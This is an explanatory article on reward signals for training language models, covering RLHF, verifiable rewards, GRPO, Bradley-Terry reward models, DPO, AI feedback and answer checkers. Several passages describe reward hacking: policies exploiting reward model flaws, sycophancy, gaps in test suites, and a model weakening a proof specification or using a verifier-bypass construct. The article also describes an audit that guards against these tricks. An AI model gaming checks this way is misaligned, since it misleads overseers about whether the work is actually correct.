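# Reward Signals and Feedback Methods for Reasoning Models and for Chat Alignment

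## Rewards, reasoning traces and the two kinds of training

In pretraining, a developer runs a large language model over trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts its weights so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next. The resulting model continues documents fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers usually fine-tune it on written examples of good answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that these examples are slow and expensive to write, and that for qualities such as tone or creativity there is often no single correct answer. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Reward-based training makes use of this. The model writes its own outputs, a person, program or other model evaluates them, and an algorithm makes the better ones more likely.

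Such training comes in two main kinds. Chat alignment makes the responses that users see helpful, harmless and pleasant. Its standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each output a numerical score, to people's preferences and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Reasoning training makes a model solve problems by writing out its working at length before answering. Its standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model earns a reward when its output passes an automatic check. Lambert compares two example prompts in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*. Whoever scores an explanation of opportunity cost has to weigh its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, but a short program can check an answer for the sum of all primes below 20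 by extracting the final number and comparing it with 77.

The preference-based method came first. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it from work on learning from preferences by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, which applied the idea to language models at large scale. Meanwhile, several groups, including the STaR and TRICE projects of 2022 and 2023, were training models on the correctness of their answers. The term RLVR dates from Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the team first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name fits arithmetic better than programming, where many different correct programs can pass the same tests. By his account, OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 (January 2025) were the first models to use this training successfully,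 and the rest of the industry soon followed. Reasoning models still go through a good deal of RLHF.

### The shared objective

Reinforcement learning has its own name for the model under training: the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability to every possible output. A reasoning model's output has two parts, a reasoning trace $z$ and then a final response $y$ addressed to the user. The boundary between them is a matter of formatting. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a prompt template that told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The same network produces both parts, one token at a time, so the probability of the whole output is a product over all its tokens $o_1,\dots,o_T$, trace and response alike:

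$$\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})$$

The reward $r(x,z,y)$ is a number that says how good the output was. The notation lets it depend on the trace, but many rewards in practice depend only on the final response, or on one number inside it. Training then aims to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,z,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

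The first term is the average reward over prompts and over outputs sampled from the policy. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages, over outputs sampled from the policy, the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the reference would rarely produce.

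Liu and colleagues give the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a learned reward model is imperfect, and an unconstrained policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting better at the task. The penalty also steadies training when the reward is noisy.

RLVR uses the same objective. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) states it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the dominant algorithm for reasoning training optimises this objective, inherited from the RLHF literature. The two kinds of training differ more in how they set $\beta$. Some researchers consider the penalty needlessly conservative for long reasoning, and many reasoning projects switch it off. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets $\beta=0$, citing recent practice,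 and the open models OLMo 3 and Magistral were also trained without the penalty. DeepSeek-AI kept it with a coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

It helps to know what the penalty would do if training ran to its optimum. The best policy then has a closed form, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive on the way to other methods:

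$$\pi^*(z,y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z,y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,z,y)/\beta}$$

With a pass-or-fail reward, the odds of any passing output against any failing one rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. The odds between two passing outputs stay the same as under the reference model. The penalty therefore still lets the reward strongly favor passing outputs, and it mostly preserves the reference model's mix of ways to pass.

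The penalty gives much weaker protection against a faulty reward. An incorrect output that the check accepts gets the same factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ as a correct one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows formally that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not affect the direction. Outputs that exploit the check stay rare only if they were rare under the reference policy and the trained policy has stayed close to it.

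### How one number changes every token

Most algorithms that pursue this objective are policy-gradient methods. The model samples an output, which receives a score. For each token, the algorithm computes the small change to the weights that would have made that token more likely and multiplies it by a number that reflects the score. The update makes the token more likely in that context if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the update to two factors, the direction of the change and a judgment of how good the result was.

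The logarithm of an output's probability is a sum over its tokens, so when there is one score for the whole output, every token gets the same multiplier:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[A\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $A$ is the score after the adjustment described below, and the formula leaves out the KL term. The sum runs over the trace as well as the response. Suppose the model works on the primes problem for 2,000 tokens and ends with 77. The checker scores only the 77, but the update also raises the probability of the correct list of primes, a false start that the model abandoned, an addition error that it later fixed, and any padding.

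The method still works because training repeats the process over a very large number of samples. A habit that appears more often in successful outputs than in failed ones becomes more likely overall, while one that is equally common in both stays about as likely as before. Lambert summarises this by saying that the algorithm increases the likelihood of behaviours that correlate with correct answers. A habit that correlates with correct answers can therefore become entrenched even if it contributes nothing to them.

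The reward also provides little information per token. The essay *bits per sample* points out that pretraining supplies a signal on every token, whereas a reasoning run may need tens of thousands of tokens to yield one reward. If that reward is pass or fail, it carries at most one bit.

Some methods assign credit more finely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that early RLHF work popularised, trains a second large network to predict the eventual reward from each point in the output, which gives each token its own multiplier. Process rewards score each intermediate step of a solution separately.

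### Advantages within a group

The raw reward is a poor multiplier for the gradient. If a reward model gives every output a positive number, training on any sample raises its probability, even if the sample is bad, and it takes many samples to distinguish good outputs from bad ones through the noise. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the policy would typically get on that prompt. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. A baseline that does not depend on the output leaves the average gradient unchanged and can make the gradient estimates much less noisy.

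Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, gets its baseline by sampling. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ outputs, and output $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This removes the need for PPO's second network, which takes up memory and is difficult to train. Like PPO, GRPO clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved a set distance in the favoured direction on a batch, moving it further does not improve the training objective. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 outputs per question and 32 questions per training step.

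In a group of eight outputs where two are correct, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for each correct output and 0.0625 for each incorrect one. They add up to 1.5, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.5/8}=0.433$. Each correct output gets $(1-0.25)/0.433=+1.73$ and each incorrect one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433=-0.58$. Every token carries its output's value as a multiplier, so all the tokens of an incorrect output get -0.58 even if its reasoning was good until the last line. Other success counts give the following values.

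| Correct outputs out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | -0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | -0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | -1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | -2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

When every output in a group receives the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. Each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and only the KL term, if there is one, has any effect. This often happens when a problem is very easy or very hard for the model. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will produce a group of eight with no correct answer about 92% of the time, and the computation used to generate those eight traces is wasted. Wang and colleagues describe the common remedy, which is to discard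 such groups and train only on prompts where the outcomes differ. Both OLMo 3 and Magistral do this.

The division by the standard deviation is more contested. It enlarges the advantages on questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. In the example, the two correct outputs would then get +0.75 and the six incorrect ones -0.25. Lambert sees a drawback in the variant because it gives less weight to a lone success on a hard problem, which may be the most valuable output in the batch. OLMo 3 was nevertheless trained without the division, and Magistral was trained with normalisation over a larger batch of prompts.

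The division also makes the advantage independent of the reward's scale, which matters to a designer who uses a reward model. If the model gives six outputs a score of 2.00 and two outputs 2.01, the advantages are again -0.58 and +1.73, although a gap of 0.01 may be only noise. Pass-or-fail rewards often tie and leave many groups empty, but finely graded scores seldom tie, so the policy gets an update from nearly every group whether or not the differences mean anything.

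### Sorting the feedback methods

Neither the objective nor the update specifies where the reward comes from. The methods that supply it can be sorted by who or what does the judging, what is judged, and what form the judgment takes.

The judge may be a person, a program or a model. People are too slow to score every sample in a large training run, so they usually supply the data that a reward model learns from. A checker is a program that compares an output with a known answer, a test suite or a formal rule. A grader is a language model that scores outputs when no reference answer exists. According to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), learned judges can be biased or uncertain, while programs can fail outright or accept outputs that do not meet the requirement their designers had in mind.

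A judge may look at the final response, the separate steps of a solution, or the text of the reasoning trace. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that methods tend to favour outcome rewards, which score only the result, because they are simple, cheap to annotate and easy to use across tasks. In the methods above, the update changes the whole output, whichever part the judge looks at.

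The verdict may be a comparison between outputs, a score, or a pass or fail. All three discard the judge's reasons. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* calls preference training the extreme case because it compresses everything a person might have said about two responses into a single number.

| | Chat alignment, typically | Reasoning training, typically |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what judges | A reward model fitted to preferences, or a grader | A checker |
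| What it judges | The final response | The final answer; sometimes the steps |
| Form of the verdict | Comparisons, which the reward model turns into a score | Pass or fail |

Real systems sometimes combine the two kinds of training. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning, using rule-based rewards for the answer and the format, and placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. For the full R1 model, it added learned rewards on general requests. The helpfulness reward applied only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety reward applied to the whole output, including the trace. Another reward, computed by a program, was the share of words in the trace that were in the target language.

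A reward model based on human feedback can also judge responses as pass or fail, as a checker does. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a method that extracts principles with yes-or-no answers from human feedback, then trains a reward model to decide whether a response satisfies a given principle.

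## Building a reward from human preference rankings

Most chatbot requests have no answer key, but developers can use RLHF to train on people's preferences instead. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT this way, and much later work follows the procedure they set out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Lambert counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of RLHF, so this older account is still worth following closely.

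### From rankings to a trained policy

The InstructGPT team used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these answers to get a starting policy. Most of the project's prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API.

For each of 33,000 prompts, a rater then ranked between four and nine sampled responses. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, with far less reading than if the rater compared each pair separately. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch, which also meant the reward model had to process each response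 only once.

The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters. The team removed its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and response. A version with 175 billion parameters could be unstable in training.

Finally, the policy wrote responses to another 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each response, and PPO updated the policy, with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned starting model. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation, but the team recovered much of the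 loss by mixing in pretraining updates.

Developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy and fitting a new reward model. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons still came from the supervised models. Later projects relied more on repetition, and Meta gathered the data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. According to Lambert, a typical smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a new batch of comparisons every week. Much of the early data is wasted while the developer and vendor work out their instructions.

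### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a score, and the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

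Here $y$ stands for the whole response, because the models of that period wrote no separate reasoning trace. Writing $y_w$ for the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ for the other, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores one response 1.2 and another 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)=0.69$, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a rater will prefer the first. If the rater does, the loss is $-\log 0.69=0.37$. If the rater prefers the second, the loss is $-\log 0.31=1.17$. The gradient widens the gap between the scores with a strength of 0.31 in the first case and narrows it with a strength of 0.69 in the second, because the correction is larger when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability. Over many comparisons, the scores settle where the predicted chances match the observed choices as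 closely as the network allows.

The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same results as 1.2 and 0.4. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the reward model could add a different constant for every prompt and fit the data equally well. A score of 1.2 therefore does not mean that a response is good, or that it is better than a response to another prompt with a score of 0.9. The InstructGPT team set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

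Preference rankings don't determine the constant that all the responses to a prompt share in their rewards, but this matters little for policy training. GRPO, for example, removes any such constant by subtracting the group's mean reward. It would be a problem for a developer who wanted to discard every response below a fixed score, because the comparisons don't determine what that score should be.

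The gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will choose one response over the other. It measures how consistently people prefer a response, and only indirectly how much better it is. The gap will be large if nearly everyone notices a small typing error, but may be close to zero if one response contains a valuable insight that only half the raters recognise. For Llama 2, Meta also asked raters how strongly they preferred a response, and added a term to the training loss that required a wider gap for stronger preferences. Lambert reports that Meta dropped this term in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

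### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Asking raters for scores directly could avoid some of these difficulties, but it introduces others. One rater's 5 out of 7 may be another's 6, and a rater's standards may drift over a long day. Comparisons need no shared scale, and they direct raters' attention to the differences between two responses to the same request. InstructGPT's raters also rated overall quality from 1 to 7, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

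In practice the two forms overlap. Many interfaces ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers then usually keep only which response won. Ratings can also be turned into pairs. Later users of UltraFeedback, an influential dataset of AI judgments, paired the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one.

A preference label only ranks one response relative to another. As Lambert notes, the winning response may just be less wrong than the alternative, and a model can still learn from such a pair. The label also omits the reason for the choice. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that its information might be out of date and suggested checking recent sources.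 The person preferred the second answer, which was more accurate, longer and more cautious. The reward model can't determine from this label which of those qualities led to the preference. It could separate them only with many other pairs in which the qualities don't all appear together.

### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the closed form for the best policy under a KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows the step that makes the method work, which is to solve that equation for the reward:

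$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The factor $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is a sum over every possible response, and nobody can compute it. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. Substituting the policy under training for $\pi^*$ gives a loss that contains no reward model:

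$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The policy's change from the reference model now serves as the score. With $\beta=0.1$, a score gap of 0.8 means that the odds of the preferred response over the other have grown by a factor of $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, since training began. Even this large a change takes only a small shift per token when each response is 200 tokens long.

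*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO and reported results as good as or better than PPO's with almost no tuning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that DPO training looks like ordinary supervised learning, with no sampling and no second network to fit. This simplicity made DPO popular among open projects, and the recipes for Tülu 3, OLMo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 all use it.

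The missing sampling step is also DPO's main weakness. Under PPO, the policy generates new responses throughout training and the reward model scores them, so a flaw that appears halfway through can still receive a low score. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs. If those pairs come from an older model that tended to ramble, while the current policy is concise but invents citations, training will further discourage rambling and provide no signal about citations. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses in a pair, so it can fall while both become less likely. The probability they lose then goes to responses that nobody has compared.

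*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well its policies generalise beyond their training data compared with policies that learn from an explicit reward. Lambert considers comparisons between outputs from the current model, or from closely related models, particularly important for effective training, but concedes that the need for them is not well documented. One remedy is to sample new pairs from the policy and label them during training, but this requires a labeller, which is often a reward model.

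The size of the loss in practice depends on the setting. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with PPO on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and the DPO version averaged 60.3. PPO runs with reasonably good reward models scored about the same as DPO, and the best of them scored higher. That is a modest gain for the extra work of fitting reward models and running PPO with several settings, although results from one small model on standard benchmarks may not hold for long training runs.

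### Comparisons made by AI

A language model can also make the comparisons. The best-known early example is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which trained a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. People supplied a short list of principles, the constitution, and a model applied them in two stages.

In the first stage, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against one principle and revises it. It repeats this with other principles, and developers fine-tune on the final revisions. The second stage produces preference data. A feedback model sees a prompt, two answers labelled A and B, and one or more principles, and chooses the answer that fits the principles better. Early versions compared the model's probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B", whereas newer ones usually let the model reason before it chooses. The rest of the procedure is the same as with human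 comparisons.

The most obvious change is in cost. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and an AI comparison less than a cent. The standard is also quicker to revise. A developer who decides that the assistant should explain its refusals would have to give human raters new instructions and pay for another round of work, but with a feedback model can edit a principle and rerun the model. *Constitutional AI* gives faster revision as one motive for the method, along with making the governing principles easier to inspect.

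AI feedback also changes the kind of error in the data. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisier but less biased than AI comparisons. Independent mistakes by many human raters tend to average out as the data grows. But several studies have found feedback models that prefer their own way of writing, and such a model makes the same error each time, so more data reinforces it. An AI-labelled dataset can therefore score higher than a human one on every measure of consistency and still move the policy further from what people want.

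It is still unclear how far AI labels can replace human ones. Some early studies found them an adequate substitute on chat tasks. Work with broader tests got the best results by sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Lambert reports that the leading companies still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, but they publish too little for outsiders to check whether it is one.

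### How accurate the signal is before training

Human raters often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, two raters from the training team made the same choice 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. Raters in a separate group, who produced none of the training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, so they could rarely tell from the data whether a label reflected a pair that raters would disagree on or a careless mistake.

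They tested the reward model by dividing the raters into five groups, training on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. It was right 69.6% of the time for the group it had not seen and 72.4% for the groups it had trained on. Some of the error came from disagreement among raters that no model could predict. If two raters from the same pool agree on 72.6% of pairs, even someone with perfect knowledge of the pool's preferences could predict a single rater's choice only 73% to 84% of the time. The figure is 73% if the raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if every pair divides them to the same degree. The reward model's accuracy was close to the bottom of this range.

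A reward model can agree with raters who are wrong. Later benchmarks mostly use pairs of responses where the developers have some independent reason to call one better. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used one, tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher in chat, reasoning and safety. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), RM-Bench then added tests of whether reward models detect subtle changes in content and avoid bias toward particular styles, and AceMath-RewardBench focused on identifying correct mathematical solutions.

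RewardBench 2 is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In every category except ties, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The test for correctness varies by subject. A program checks whether responses follow precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and people verified every mathematics item. Questions in the ties category, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. To do well on them, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one without large arbitrary gaps among the right ones. The scores below date from mid-2025, and current models may do better.

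| | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Staying on topic | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 as grader | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

A small dedicated reward model had the best average score and was nearly perfect at recognising safe and relevant responses. It was much less reliable at checking whether a response had followed an exact constraint, a check that a few lines of code can do without error. The benchmark is still in use. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests AI judges on it but leaves out the ties because they do not fit a format with one best answer.

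A reward model's benchmark score only roughly predicts how good a policy trained against it will be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. To test RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues first had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from a fixed policy, and the quality of the chosen responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores. When they then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, the relationship largely disappeared. Very weak reward models produced weak policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

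It mattered more whether the reward model and the policy came from the same starting model. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did little to improve the Tülu policy because they were built from a different model, Meta's Llama Instruct. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on a different range of prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a leading reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. These tests don't cover over-optimisation, in which a policy gradually shifts towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

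### What a ranking rewards

A preference ranking can reward any quality that a rater notices and cares about, even one that nobody could write down as a rule. For example, someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow may want reassurance along with advice, and a rater can recognise a warm reply without being able to define one. InstructGPT's outputs were more suitable for a customer assistant than GPT-3's and followed explicit instructions more often. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's outputs contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

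The raters' instructions shape these judgments. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward willingness to admit uncertainty. One of the resulting models, asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. The team suspects that raters favoured hedging and that the reward model learned this preference. The instructions also affect refusals. During training the raters put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, and InstructGPT followed most harmful instructions. Anthropic's earlier assistant instead evaded sensitive questions, and one aim of *Constitutional AI* was to train an assistant that would explain its objections.

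The method's main limit is that raters can miss errors, especially on hard problems. Suppose they compare a long, polished proof containing one invalid step with a correct but less well presented proof of the same theorem. If only a fifth of raters find the mistake and the rest choose the flawed proof, the Bradley-Terry model will fit those choices best by scoring the flawed proof about 1.4 higher. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. The policy would then learn to write proofs that look sound to someone who cannot check them. Length bias and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, start in much the same way, with raters rewarding what they can see.

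InstructGPT offers only indirect evidence for this limit, since the team did not measure how often raters misjudged difficult solutions. It generally told raters to skip comparisons that required expertise they lacked, which keeps out some bad labels but leaves the reward model with little guidance on the hardest requests. Findings from RewardBench 2 also suggest this limit. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data from different starting models, mathematical accuracy depended overwhelmingly on the starting model. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is known for its mathematics, beat Llama-based ones ten times larger. Most of these reward models' mathematical ability seems to have come from pretraining and earlier fine-tuning, with the comparisons adding little.

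With an answer key, developers can build preference pairs without human raters by marking a correct solution as preferred over an incorrect one to the same problem. They can train on these pairs with either the Bradley-Terry loss or DPO. But they can also use the answer key to reward the policy directly, without fitting a preference model.

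## Building a reward from automatic checks

A developer who wants to reward a policy directly from an answer key needs problems with known answers and a checker that matches each output to the key. For a sum of primes, the comparison takes one line of code. Most answers need more work, because a model can write the same correct answer in many ways and a simple comparison matches only some of them.

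### Matching an answer to a key

The choice of problems determines how hard the checking is. The training data for *DeepSeek-R1* included 26,000 mathematics questions whose answer is a number, expression or equation, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek-AI left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether they are correct.

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to check, but a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and the options also give clues. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) took questions with answers such as matrices and sets from the SuperGPQA benchmark and removed the options. Scores fell from 69.1 to 62.9 for OpenAI's o3 and from 69.3 to 55.6 for the open model Qwen3-235B. Some drop was expected because producing an answer is harder than choosing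 one. But in one example they examined, the Qwen model had used the options to work backwards, and it made false assumptions without them.

An answer key can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, reports mistakes in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems. *RePro* (2026), which builds mathematics problems for evaluation, guards against this by keeping a problem only if the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of its answer. Some problems have many right answers. If a question asks for an arrangement of points with a certain property, the checker should test for the property instead of comparing the output with one stored arrangement. Reviewers using the audit checklist in *ComBench* (2026) confirm that the checker does this and that it rejects plausible but incomplete arrangements.

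Developers usually tell the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as inside LaTeX's "boxed" command, and the checker extracts whatever is there. A correct solution without the box may score 0. Gupta and Joshi note that the extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. When a run's reward stays at zero, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) suggests checking the extractor, the format reward and the variation within groups early on.

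Next the checker normalises the answer, for example by removing spaces and dollar signs and rewriting equivalent LaTeX commands in one form, and compares it with the key. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a cascade of three comparisons. The checker first compares the strings, then tries to read both as numbers and accepts a relative difference of up to 0.0001, and finally uses a computer algebra system to test whether the expressions are equal. If the key is 448/15625, the string comparison would reject 0.028672, but the numerical one would accept it. Only the algebra system would match $(x+1)^2$ with $x^2+2x+1$. Algebra systems can hang on a difficult expression, so the audit stopped each check after five seconds.

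Gupta and Joshi point out that the cascade's numerical tolerance accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, so a model that miscounts 12,000 objects as 12,001 gets full reward.

A checker's configuration strongly affects which correct answers it accepts. In the audit, four checker set-ups graded the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. Two set-ups of the same library disagreed on about half of the answers. Two projects that name the same checking library may therefore have trained on quite different rewards.

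### Tests, proofs and word counts

For programming problems, the checker runs the model's code. In *Lecture 5*, Lambert gives the example of a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number, with a test that the tenth is 55. A function that returns 55 for every input would also pass, so a useful test suite needs many inputs, including edge cases.

DeepSeek-AI wrote its own tests for 7,655 problems from the competition sites Codeforces and AtCoder, which do not publish theirs. It prompted an earlier model to write programs that generate inputs meant to make slow solutions exceed the time limit, such as very long strings or a single letter repeated thousands of times. The team then used submissions known to be correct to remove invalid tests, which could fail good programs, and kept tests that exposed flaws in submissions known to be wrong. DeepSeek-AI also trained on 8,000 bug-fixing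 problems from GitHub, where the model receives the faulty code and a description of the bug and has to make every unit test pass.

Test suites that check too little accept wrong programs, and a policy in training may learn to exploit the gaps. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi. Badly written tests can also reject correct programs. In one set of tests that a language model wrote for code repairs, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference repair.

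Proofs written in a formal language such as Lean avoid the difficulty that led DeepSeek-AI to exclude proofs. A small program checks every step against the rules of logic, so a proof with an invalid step earns no reward. But Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including statements that are vacuously true and others that nobody can prove.

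The specification needs particular protection when the model can edit it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes rewards for programs that come with machine-checked proofs of correctness. A model asked for a sorting routine could add a precondition that the list is already sorted, which would make the proof trivial. It could also use a construct that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. Before a submission is scored, an audit compares its specification with the original and searches for such constructs. The audit allows extra assertions inside the routine to help the proof, but it rejects extra preconditions because they narrow the problem. A submission that fails the proof check scores lower than no submission. In runs with a 35-billion-parameter model, audit failures fell close to zero on two tasks and to 0.4% of submissions on a third.

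Instruction constraints such as "answer in at most 100 words" can be checked without an answer key. The checker removes the reasoning trace, counts the words in the final response by splitting it at spaces, and compares the total with the limit. The developer has to decide details such as whether headings count and whether a hyphenated compound is one word. The check rewards only meeting the constraint, so even an empty response passes, and the developer needs another reward for the content.

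### Model-based answer matchers

Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers that contain ordinary language or depend on context. "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same answer, and so are $0.5\pi$ and 90° in a geometry problem, but a program needs a separate rule for each case. *TinyV* (2025) identifies natural language, in either the response or the answer key, as the main reason these checkers reject correct answers.

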